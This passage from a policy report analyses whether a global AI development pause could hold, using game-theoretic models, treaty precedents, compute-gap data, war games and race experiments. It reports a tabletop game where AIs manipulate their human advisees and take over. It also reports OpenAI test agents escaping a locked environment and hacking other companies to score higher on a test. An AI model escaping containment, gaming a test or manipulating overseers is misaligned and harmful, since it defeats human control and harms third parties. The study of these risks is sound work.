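Polborn compares groups of different sizes while keeping the most reckless player's preferences fixed, but in practice a larger group is more likely to include someone very reckless. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes this effect in a race among many development teams. With more teams, it is more likely that at least one always ignores safety, and that team would win. Unsafe development then prevails under a wider range of conditions in which everyone would be better off with safety.

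A crowded field may both weaken each developer's temptation and make it more likely that one developer is willing to take extreme risks. These models describe races without an agreement, so they are only indirect evidence about pauses. Gan cites work by Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane to support the view that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake.

### What whaling and the ozone layer suggest

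The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Its rules exempted any member that objected in time, and Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union did. Peru later withdrew its objection, and so did Japan after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006. Japan hunted under an exception for scientific research until 2019, when it left the commission and returned to commercial whaling.

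The moratorium survived because none of these opponents was pivotal. Norwegian whaling gave Norway no power over other members, and most of them no longer had a whaling industry to lose business. A frontier developer outside an AI pause would affect the parties much more directly, because its progress could threaten their security.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It gave countries a reason to join, because those that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. Parties had to stop importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. Later rules banned CFC exports to non-parties and imports from them of certain products containing CFCs.

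The economist Scott Barrett has argued that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile for each country to join and comply, an idea that Gan applies to AI. Trade limits can provide that incentive, but only if enough countries take part.

In a simple example, ten equally large economies can join a treaty that costs each member 4. Members stop trading certain goods with non-members, and each lost trading partner costs a country 1. The example leaves out the environmental benefit, which a country largely gets whether or not it joins. If six other countries have joined, joining costs 7 (4 for the treaty and 3 for lost partners), while staying out costs 6. If seven have joined, joining costs 6 and staying out costs 7. Once the treaty has eight members, each of them prefers to stay and both outsiders prefer to join.

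A participation threshold removes the risk of ratifying first. If the treaty takes effect only after eight countries have ratified it, the early ones aren't bound by it while they wait. The Montreal Protocol needed at least 11 ratifications, from countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of 1986 world consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

In the same example, a large economy's refusal can keep every other country out. Suppose one country accounts for three of the ten equal shares of trade, and seven small countries account for one each. If the large country refuses to join, each small country can have at most six fellow members, and all of them are better off staying out. If only one small country refuses instead, the others still want to join.

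An AI pause could be set to start only once parties with 80% of frontier capacity had joined, which would ensure that no party stopped while most of its rivals carried on. But a single opponent with 30% of capacity could then prevent the pause from starting, which an opponent with 5% could not do alone.

Some opponents of the Montreal Protocol had financial reasons, not just threats, to drop their opposition. China and India joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to help developing countries with the cost of complying. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had resisted regulation but came to support international limits in 1986, and it could expect to sell substitutes. By 2009, every country had joined.

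Trade limits could work similarly for AI because few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. They would have less effect on an outsider that had already stockpiled many chips or could make its own. A country that expected superintelligence to bring it decisive power might also accept a very large loss of trade, whereas producing CFCs gave a country little power over its neighbours.

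### How one draft treaty treats non-members

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, have drafted a treaty built around the United States and China. In the conference version of their paper, they predict that without global enforcement, the next closest developer would undermine a deal between those two countries, probably within a couple of years. Their draft therefore includes rules for states that never join.

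| Area | Treatment of non-members |
|---|---|
| AI chips and the equipment to make them | Parties presume that any sale is forbidden |
| Other chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology | Parties may sell them only with authorisation |
| Intelligence | Parties are free to look for dangerous AI work, and the treaty encourages them to |
| Evidence of work towards superintelligence | Parties may impose sanctions, restrict assets and visas, and appeal to the UN Security Council |
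| Last resort | Parties may sabotage or seize chips, or attack AI hardware |

The restrictions on ordinary chips could be a stronger incentive than those on AI chips, because many everyday products use ordinary chips. Members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, but each sale would be tracked. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering new members security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. They expect nearly every state to join a coalition led by the two powers.

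Taiwan is a special case because much of the supply chain is there. Scher and colleagues propose an arrangement like Taiwan's existing one for nuclear technology, under which it accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The clauses on force are the most controversial. Any party may use force if it has credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence or is about to start. It must limit the attack to stopping that development, publish its reasons and stop when the danger has passed. The other parties promise not to retaliate, but a non-member has not promised this and might regard an attack on its data centres as an act of war. Scher and colleagues base these clauses on the right to self-defence in the UN Charter, but lawyers disagree about whether that right covers threats that are not imminent.

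The cited precedents include the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so these cases provide little evidence about a nuclear-armed outsider.

The draft also gives its two leading members much more protection than anyone else. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that must unanimously approve any short-notice inspection of a suspicious site. Either could block an inspection of its own territory, although the other could still use its intelligence services. This veto may be necessary to get both countries to join, but it leaves the treaty weakest against the parties whose breakout would do the most harm.

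### Could enforcement be more dangerous than the opponents?

Some critics oppose a global pause even if it would work. They argue that an institution powerful enough to stop every government and company from developing AI could become a permanent global tyranny, which they consider a catastrophe in its own right. They also fear that a coalition convinced of AI's danger would go to war with countries outside it.

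The draft treaty partly supports this worry. Inspectors would have to approve medium-sized training runs. Governments would ban some research. The treaty's staff could monitor where certain researchers work and arrange for American and Chinese officials to interview them. The executive council could amend the treaty without the consent of the other members.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse these powers, but think continuing the race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence and managed to control it, perhaps one to ten people would have unrivalled economic and military power. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites, restrict exports and keep some research secret. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow powers, shared control among several countries and transparency.

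Their comparison holds only if someone can control superintelligence, which they doubt. If nobody can, the race threatens extinction rather than dictatorship, and critics have to weigh that risk against the risk of tyranny from enforcement. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far away or fairly easy to make safe will give much more weight to the danger from enforcement.

Another reply is that some pauses need much less power than this treaty would create. In the example above, a ten-month pause by the leading developers could work even if no one else joined. Over a longer period, more actors could become dangerous as better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would need only about 40 in five years,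 and inspectors would struggle to find a cluster that small.

This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. If the research ban succeeded, governments could leave small computers unmonitored, but they would have to police what scientists study and publish. Without the ban, a long pause would require monitoring ever smaller groups of chips, and Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all.

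## How starting conditions change the chance that a pause holds

How long a pause between two governments can last depends on who is ahead, how many chips each side has, what each expects to win in a race and how dangerous that race would be. In Gan's main example, the leader is six months ahead, the follower relies mostly on diffusion, and the pause stops working after 18.9 months. The table shows how changing one condition affects that duration.

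| Starting condition | Last workable month |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed, instead of 13% | 8.0 |
| Follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's speed | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader, and no diffusion | Never |
| Equal capability, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Leader expects 55% of control after a race, instead of 50% | 10.8 |
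| Leader expects 45% of control after a race | 25.7 |
| Compute doubles every three months, instead of six | 10.9 |

These months are illustrations rather than forecasts.

### Closer computing capacity

In the main example, the follower gets 81% of its early progress from diffusion, and its own research is as slow as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. Gan then gives the follower more compute and less diffusion, while keeping its six-month lag and initial speed the same. When diffusion supplies 41% of early progress, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6 months.

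Both followers start at the same speed, but the window also shrinks faster during the pause for the follower with no diffusion, because a follower's own research doesn't fade as diffusion does and grows with the stock of chips. After two years, the follower in the main example still needs 48% of its original catch-up time, while the one with no diffusion needs only 28%.

Without diffusion, a follower that breaks out *d* months into a pause catches up after

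*T*(*d*) = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γ*L*)) × e^(−γ*d*)/κ]

Here *L* is the lag in months, κ is the follower's research speed as a share of the leader's, and γ is the monthly growth of research speed, about 5.8%. A longer lead can make up for a smaller advantage in compute, and vice versa. For the pause to work even on its first day, the leader must be 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal compute, 7.3 months ahead of one with half as much, or 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter.

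Cheap monitoring matters most when rivals are similar. A follower with equal compute and a six-month lag catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The countries would refuse to pay for that much monitoring at the original cost but would agree at half the cost, and the pause could then begin.

### Equal capability

If both countries have equally good models, a country that breaks out of the pause immediately takes the lead. The main example assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. Under that assumption, no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout when their models are equally good.

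Gan therefore asks how many months of full-speed development a lead must equal to be decisive. If six months is enough, a pause never works. If it takes nine months, the pause can hold until month 5.7, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. Equal rivals can sustain a pause only when a small lead is of little use. A pause would be much harder to sustain if a country could quickly turn a lead into a military advantage.

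The leader's chips also multiply during the pause, which can shorten how long the pause holds in Gan's main example. That example assumes the leader's own breakout would take a fixed 12 months to become decisive. If it instead takes 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the leader is the harder country to deter, and the last month in which the pause is workable falls from 18.9 to 12.4.

### Unequal stakes

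The main example assumes that each country would win half of the control at stake in a race. A leader might expect more, which makes the follower less willing to cooperate. With 45% of control, the follower's payoffs are:

- Mutual restraint: 0.9 × (1 + 1.8) − 0.2 = 2.32, down from 2.5.
- A race: 0.6 × (1 + 1.8) − 0.8 = 0.88, down from 1.0.
- A successful breakout: 3.2, as before.

It now takes a 38% chance of timely discovery to deter the follower, up from 32%, and the follower will pay slightly less for monitoring. Together these changes lengthen the shortest workable response window from 6.89 months to 8.94. If the leader expects 60% of control, the shortest workable window is 11.15 months and the pause fails after month 2.9.

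Gan assumes that the countries divide control after a pause in the same proportions as after a race. An agreement could instead promise the follower a larger share of the benefits from AI. This would raise the follower's payoff from pausing without improving its prospects in a race, though the leader would have to accept a smaller share.

### Faster growth in compute

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which looks somewhat fast. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or doubled about every seven months. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months.

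If compute doubled every nine months and the initial lag and catch-up time stayed the same, the last workable month would be about month 26 under Gan's equations. But a pause could change how many chips companies buy. They might buy fewer because they couldn't use them for training, or more to be ready for the restart.

Slower AI progress barely changes the date, but it makes a pause less useful. If full-speed development from automated engineering to superhuman science takes 36 months instead of 18, a three-year mutual pause leaves a 10.3% risk of catastrophe rather than 2.3%.

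### Too much danger and too little

In Gan's game, greater danger makes a pause easier to sustain only up to a point. The table shows the results when the three risks of catastrophe are scaled up and down and everything else stays the same.

| Risk if neither, one or both advance | Gain from mutual restraint | Shortest workable window | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10%, 20% | 1.05 | 17.8 months | No |
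| 10%, 20%, 40% (main example) | 1.50 | 6.9 months | Until month 18.9 |
| 12.5%, 25%, 50% | 1.73 | 4.2 months | Until a breakout could no longer succeed before the scheduled restart |
| 15%, 30%, 60% | 1.95 | None | No |

Halving the risks makes a race less frightening, so the countries will pay for less monitoring, but it also makes a breakout more attractive, so they need more monitoring. With both effects, the countries need a longer window than the 12 months they have.

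Raising the risks by a quarter helps the pause hold, but raising them by half makes the threat to restart no longer credible. A country that restarted would win back control worth 0.4 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.8, but it would lose 0.9, with 0.6 going to development and 0.3 to the added danger to its survival. It would do better to keep waiting, so its rival could break out without fearing a response.

An agreement can have an opening date as well as a closing date, such as months 6.1 and 10.4 in Gan's simulation, because a race before the opening date is too deadly for the threat to restart to be credible. Safety research could bring the opening date forward, so governments that fund it before the pause might avoid the early months when the threat isn't credible.

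In Gan's lower-risk simulation, a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, and the pause fails almost immediately. Halving the cost of monitoring makes the pause last until month 5.3.

Perceived danger may also make governments more willing to accept inspections. Finke argues that states worry less about sovereignty when they strongly believe in a risk, and points to the nuclear inspections states accepted under the NPT. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Leaders who saw a similar danger in AI might accept monitoring they would reject today.

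### Does a capability gap help?

Roussel and colleagues find that states race when they are nearly even, because a little extra speed can decide the contest. A wide gap can make the frontrunner willing to pause while the follower races alone. Their formulas give the range of *C*, how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning, that leads to each outcome. The table uses the same values for the winner's advantage, risk and uncertainty as the earlier examples.

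| Capability gap | Frontrunner's chance of winning at equal speed | Both race | Only the follower races | A mutual pause is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | *C* below 1.59 | Never | *C* of 1.59 or more |
| 0.1 | 73% | *C* below 2.79 | Never | *C* of 2.79 or more |
| 0.2 | 88% | *C* below 1.35 | *C* from 1.35 to 3.56 | *C* of 3.56 or more |
| 0.3 | 95% | Never | *C* below 3.93 | *C* of 3.93 or more |

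Exact parity is better for a pause than a small gap. Two equal states need less fear of catastrophe to make a mutual pause stable, although they need to trust each other. At a gap of 0.1, the follower is more tempted to race, and the frontrunner is secure enough to pause alone only if *C* is above 4.3. At a gap of 0.2, the follower has to be more afraid before it will pause, but at that level of fear the frontrunner would pause even alone, and neither has to trust the other.

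In both models, once one actor is ahead, the follower is the main obstacle to a pause, because racing is its best chance of overtaking the leader or, in Gan's game, because it expects a small share of control.

Roussel and colleagues disagree with Gan about whether a longer lead helps a pause hold because their models treat a lead differently. Roussel and colleagues let each state choose only once, so neither can discover a breakout and respond. Extra time therefore has no value in their model, and a lead affects only who is likely to win. In Gan's model, a longer lead gives extra time but doesn't change the leader's share of control, so it has no effect on who wins. Gan acknowledges that the two effects would work against each other if a real lead had both. Which effect is stronger probably depends on monitoring, since the extra time is useful only if someone notices the breakout.

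### Why greater fear has opposite effects in the two models

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a sufficiently frightened state pauses whatever its rival does. In Gan's game, danger can destroy the threat that holds a pause together. Much of the difference comes from how the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of countries racing:

| Countries racing | Gan's main example | Roussel and colleagues, at parity |
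|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| One | 20% | 12% |
| Both | 40% | 15% |

In Gan's example, responding to a breakout doubles the risk, so a frightened country would rather wait. In the other model, responding adds only about three percentage points to the risk, so a country keeps waiting only if it fears catastrophe very much.

The countries in Gan's game are also much less afraid of catastrophe. Surviving without control is worth 1 to them and gaining control adds 4, so on the scale used by Roussel and colleagues, *C* is only 0.25. Raising *C* in Gan's game, without changing the probabilities, produces three different situations:

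- Below 0.75, the threat to restart is credible and monitoring can deter a breakout.
- Between 0.75 and 2, each country would like to advance while the other waits, but would rather wait than join a race. Monitoring can't deter a breakout because neither would respond.
- Above 2, each country prefers to pause whatever the other does, so the pause needs no threat.

Rising fear of AI could therefore weaken a pause before making it secure. The boundaries depend on invented payoffs, but the middle situation gives reason to doubt that more alarm about AI always makes an agreement more stable.

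### How far behind is China?

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has been American since 2023. Epoch AI compared models released through December 2025 and found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Finke assumes a similar gap for a future treaty and warns that the signatories' incentives may be sensitive to its size.

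Individual scores are less certain than this average suggests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154.0, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 159.4. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released that September, scored 145.3, with a range of 139.8 to 153.2. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 8.7-point difference equals about seven and a half months of progress. But the ranges overlap, so the real gap could be much smaller.

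The estimated lag also depends on how the models are compared. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, new models appear every few weeks or months rather than continuously. Matching a Chinese model with the next stronger American one underestimates the lag, and matching it with the next weaker one overestimates it. Comparing smooth trends avoids this problem but hides sudden jumps.

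Stanford's 2026 report concluded that the gap between the US and China had "effectively closed". According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026, and the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. This conflicts with Epoch's ranking, but the response window depends on how many months a developer would need to catch up, which a percentage difference in scores doesn't measure.

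In a more recent comparison by Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the national gap could have narrowed, although the comparison isn't between countries. The average difference was eight points, which would take nearly seven months to close at the usual rate of progress. The AI Futures Project assumes a lead of four to eight months, which is consistent with most of this evidence but not with Stanford's claim of near parity.

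### How much computing capacity does each country have?

The gap in chips is much clearer. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. By an older Epoch AI measure, in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters, and China had 15%.

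These figures probably miss some Chinese capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because little information is public. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total, which could be anywhere from roughly 1.6 to 2.9 million given the uncertainty about smuggling alone. The smuggling estimate also leaves out foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent, which would be less useful in a breakout because the host country could cut off access.

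Like the follower in Gan's main example, China has a clear disadvantage in compute, but a smaller one than the example implies. Epoch's figures put China's capacity at between a seventh and a fifth of America's. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, China's own research could run at 37% to 45% of the American speed. In the closest case, the follower's research runs at 42% of the leader's speed and it catches up in 7.6 months.

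That comparison doesn't show how long a real pause would last, because Epoch counts all AI chips, including those that serve customers, and no single Chinese project controls them all. Gan's much lower figure of 13% comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need a year to catch up, not from a chip count. Either Chinese developers get much less research out of their compute than the square-root rule predicts, or they could catch up sooner than that estimate suggests. Which of these is true matters less if monitoring is cheap. At half the monitoring cost in the main example, a pause with the 42% follower would still work after a year.

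China's position may also weaken. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory that year.

Slower growth in Chinese compute would lengthen the response window, but protecting research secrets might do more. In Gan's simulation, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the initial catch-up time, and halving diffusion adds 2.9 months.

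### Leading companies are much closer together

A pause among American companies would begin with rivals of nearly equal capability. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 154.0, 152.0 and 149.9, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The roughly four-point gap between Google and Anthropic equals about three and a half months of progress at the usual rate. The lead can also change quickly. In Epoch AI's list of record scores, Google overtook OpenAI on 31 March 2025 and lost the record 16 days later.

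Close competition between AI companies resembles Gan's case of equal capability, where a pause works only if a small lead isn't decisive. Gan's payoffs describe countries rather than companies, so Gan's dates don't apply here. A company a few months ahead might win many customers, but its government could still punish it for breaking the pause, and could do so without starting a race. Inspectors would also have relatively few owners to monitor. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

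## What exercises and experiments show

In the formal models, governments know their payoffs and choose the best reply to a rival. Real officials may misjudge the rival or act out of fear, so researchers also study how people behave when they play the roles of the parties. The evidence comes from role-playing games, an online experiment and, since August 2026, races between language models. None of it measures how likely a real pause is to fail.

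### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions it invents and divides its AI research among projects, and it can keep either choice secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. A team that deploys the most advanced AI rolls to find out whether that AI is safe.

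*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, who came from AI companies, think tanks, insurers, universities and student groups. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

The findings are the reflections of three facilitators, with no controlled comparison. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games. Later, each listed what seemed to recur, using the forms and some reports written for clients, and they sorted their answers together, so "common" describes their impression rather than a count. They had also designed the game, co-wrote the paper, and had swapped lessons for years, so their accounts are not independent.

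The facilitators saw companies race in almost every game in which all research was public. The companies urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves. But the designers had built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the racing is weak evidence about the real world. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) goes too far in reporting that the project "validates" alarm about runaway competition.

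The players' decisions at the end of the race are more informative. No team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern, even though many players knew about the dangers of AI and, in almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the choice to wait.

### Agreements made early and late

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. In some of these, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the parties had put effort into verification. Usually at least one party with substantial research capacity cheated, which this report calls a breakout by a party that matters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report whether stronger verification led to less cheating, a comparison that would test Gan's account of deterrence.

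Timing seemed to matter a lot. Governments often began serious negotiations only when somebody was about to finish the race, and these talks usually failed to satisfy both sides. Parties often broke the hasty agreements they made, and cyberattacks or military conflict followed. The best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several years and then signed treaties with strict verification. Games also often went better when players paused before anyone reached AGI, although the facilitators thought this choice might be less realistic.

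Early cooperation may not have caused those better outcomes, because groups that cooperated early may have been more cautious or trusting from the start. Still, the pattern fits the repeated version of RAND's prisoner's dilemma, in which restraint is easier while AGI is far off. Players sometimes stopped before the prize existed, but none stopped when they were about to claim it.

The games also suggest two ways for a pause to end that the formal models mostly leave out, the first of which is a change of government. The game included an American presidential election every two turns, and the facilitators report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and existing agreements. This may reflect the players more than the parties, since even American players struggled to switch between portraying Democratic and Republican presidents.

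The other is an attack. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. The facilitators came to see guaranteeing each state's autonomy as critical to a good outcome, because a state that expects to survive a rival's victory has less reason to attack. They also doubted that any existing mechanism could make a winner honour that guarantee. In Gan's game, a country that discovers a breakout can restart its own programme or keep waiting, but a real government might decide that neither would save it and attack instead.

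### When the strongest government wants a pause

The AI Futures Project runs tabletop exercises, and one player has published an account of two games that began from different assumptions. One of them, an American-led game, resembled Plan A.

| | American-led game | Chinese-led game |
|---|---|---|
| Government seeking restraint | United States | China |
| How it was played | More competent and more worried about AI than the player expects | Competent, worried about AI and unwilling to accept American dominance |
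| Its position | Ahead in compute and influence | Behind in both |
| Result | The pause succeeded and humans kept control | China got no agreement and the AIs took over |

The player attributed the difference to what each government could expect without a deal. The United States would probably have won a race, at some risk of losing control, so China was happy to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even trading partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the Americans to support it. In the Chinese-led game, the United States was ahead and unworried, and China had nothing comparable to offer it.

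The Chinese-led game also started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. Another person involved thought China could have done better by pressing for a deal sooner and more aggressively.

Two games are too few to separate the effects of leadership, timing and individual players. Much of the contrast between them also follows from their opening assumptions, because committing the United States to a pause removes the most powerful opponent a pause could have. The games therefore help show the value of such a commitment, but not its likelihood. They also reveal little about abandonment, since by this account the American-led pause succeeded and the Chinese government never obtained one.

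The games raised complications that a model with two governments would leave out. One participant played the AIs, whose goals could be harmful, and used conflicts between humans to advance those goals, often by persuading the people the AIs advised. In the Chinese-led game, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing capacity. A month of chip production in Taiwan was then larger relative to the remaining capacity, so control of the factories mattered more than it had at the start.

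In another set of exercises, RAND asked participants how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought AGI would give its first developer an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This agrees with the models in which a pause is harder to sustain when a small lead is decisive. A government that bypassed its usual procedures might also leave a pause faster than its rivals expected.

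### How people respond to a rival's unsafe move

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives firmer evidence about reactions, because everyone played under the same rules and the researchers recorded every move. They paired people recruited online and had each person run a company. In every round, a company moved forward one step by developing safely or one and a half steps by developing unsafely. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

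The company that had gone further won 100 points, or the two split the points if they were level. A winner could then lose everything it had earned. The chance of this rose with the share of its moves that were unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A company that finished behind always kept its earnings from the rounds.

These rules make a single unsafe move very attractive if the rival does not answer it. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, the average payoffs are:

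| What happens | Company that moves first | Its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both play safe throughout | 59 | 59 |
| One makes a single unsafe move and the rival never answers | 99 | 9 |
| The rival answers with one unsafe move of its own | 54 | 54 |

Players who expect others to respond to an unsafe move therefore have no reason to make one, much as the threat to restart removes the reason in Gan's game. Nobody could respond to an unsafe move in the last round, but nobody knows which round is last.

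The researchers analysed data from 338 participants. Before collecting it, they predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. They found no significant evidence for either prediction.

They then looked for other patterns and found that people tended to copy their rivals. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe rather than safe. This is the closest any of these studies comes to bilateral abandonment.

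The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about a quarter lower for each step of lead, but this result was barely statistically significant and disappeared in one version of the analysis. After the player had played unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated odds were slightly higher for each step of lead. The researchers also caution that none of these associations proves that one move caused the next.

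People also responded to risk much less sharply than theory predicted. In a simulation of the same game where successful strategies spread through a population, companies play unsafe 98% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and only 2% of the time at 90%. The simulation matched the participants more closely once the researchers added a lot of random behaviour. Governments may be similarly imprecise in following the exact thresholds in other models of pauses, so one might leave well before the calculated date or stay well past it.

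Unlike in a pause, the companies in the experiment had no agreement to break, and even those that chose safe moves kept advancing. A company's unsafe moves also risked only its own earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm its rival too. People might be more reluctant to respond to a rival's departure with unsafe moves of their own if doing so endangered everyone.

### Language models in the same race

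Language models are tempting substitutes for people because they can play thousands of rounds cheaply. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had each of seven models play the two-company race against copies of itself, and compared the models' moves with the human data. The team included both researchers behind the human experiment.

| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | What best predicted an unsafe move |
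|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the companies |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing clearly |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as the human one, but it did not behave like a typical person. The researchers compared races against 11 common patterns. Human players produced all 11, while 52% of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none. Nearly all of the Claude models' races followed two patterns, both opening with safe moves. A simulated negotiation between copies of one model could therefore miss the unusual government that breaks a pause.

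Instructions about character also affected the models' choices far more than people's own attitudes to risk affected theirs. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised its share of unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points. A forecast of a pause made with such models would therefore depend heavily on how the forecaster described the governments.

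It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension thoroughly, but on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model that was not among the seven. Its answers were right in:

- 97% of questions about the rules
- 100% of questions about the payoff from a single round
- 37% of questions that required working out the current state of the race
- 22% of questions about how a move would change that state
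- 17% of questions about average payoffs

The way the game was presented also affected the model's play. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story told around the game affected the model's moves when P meant safe but not when Q did, even though the rules were identical. The larger models may understand the game much better, but the study does not establish this.

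### More competitors

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in races with three, four or five companies. Adding competitors had no single effect:

| Companies in the race | Unsafe moves, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe moves, GPT-5.4-nano | Each company's payoff per round if all play safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 27% | 87% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 22% | 84% | −0.20 |

The last column shows why even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret. If *k* of *N* companies play safe, each of them earns 4/(*k* + 1.5(*N* − *k*)) − 1 in that round, so when all of them play safe, each earns less as the group grows. Each company's share of a tied prize also shrinks, from 33 points with three companies to 20 with five, and the instructions get longer. The researchers also ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

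A company's position had no consistent effect either. Without instructions about character, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. Told to accept more risk, it played unsafe more often when leading than when last, perhaps because many earlier unsafe moves had put it in the lead.

None of these exercises or experiments varied how concentrated the opposition was while holding its total capacity fixed. In the language model races, every added company was as fast as the others, so the number of competitors and their combined capacity rose together. Between the two AI Futures Project games, the strongest government changed from supporting a pause to resisting one, but China's aims also changed.

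The facilitators of Intelligence Rising tried adding teams in early, less structured games. Teams with neither advanced AI research nor the power to regulate it rarely affected the outcome. This informally supports the idea that a pause could survive the refusal or departure of actors far from the frontier. However, nobody split one strong team into several weaker ones.

A direct test would let players agree to pause AI development, then leave openly or cheat in secret. Some groups would face one outsider with 30% of the world's capacity, and others would face six with 5% each, under otherwise identical rules. Researchers could count how often one player's exit led to another's in each kind of group, then let the six outsiders pool their capacity to see whether any difference disappeared.

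## Who joined and who refused in the 2026 slowdown efforts

In 2026, several AI companies stopped some of their own work for safety reasons, and the heads of the largest ones called for the whole industry to slow down. But as of 3 December, no joint halt of frontier development is known to have taken effect. The evidence, which comes from company statements, news reports and legal commentary, shows what companies did alone and what they said they would do together, but not how long they would have kept an agreement.

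### Companies that stopped on their own

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a locked environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

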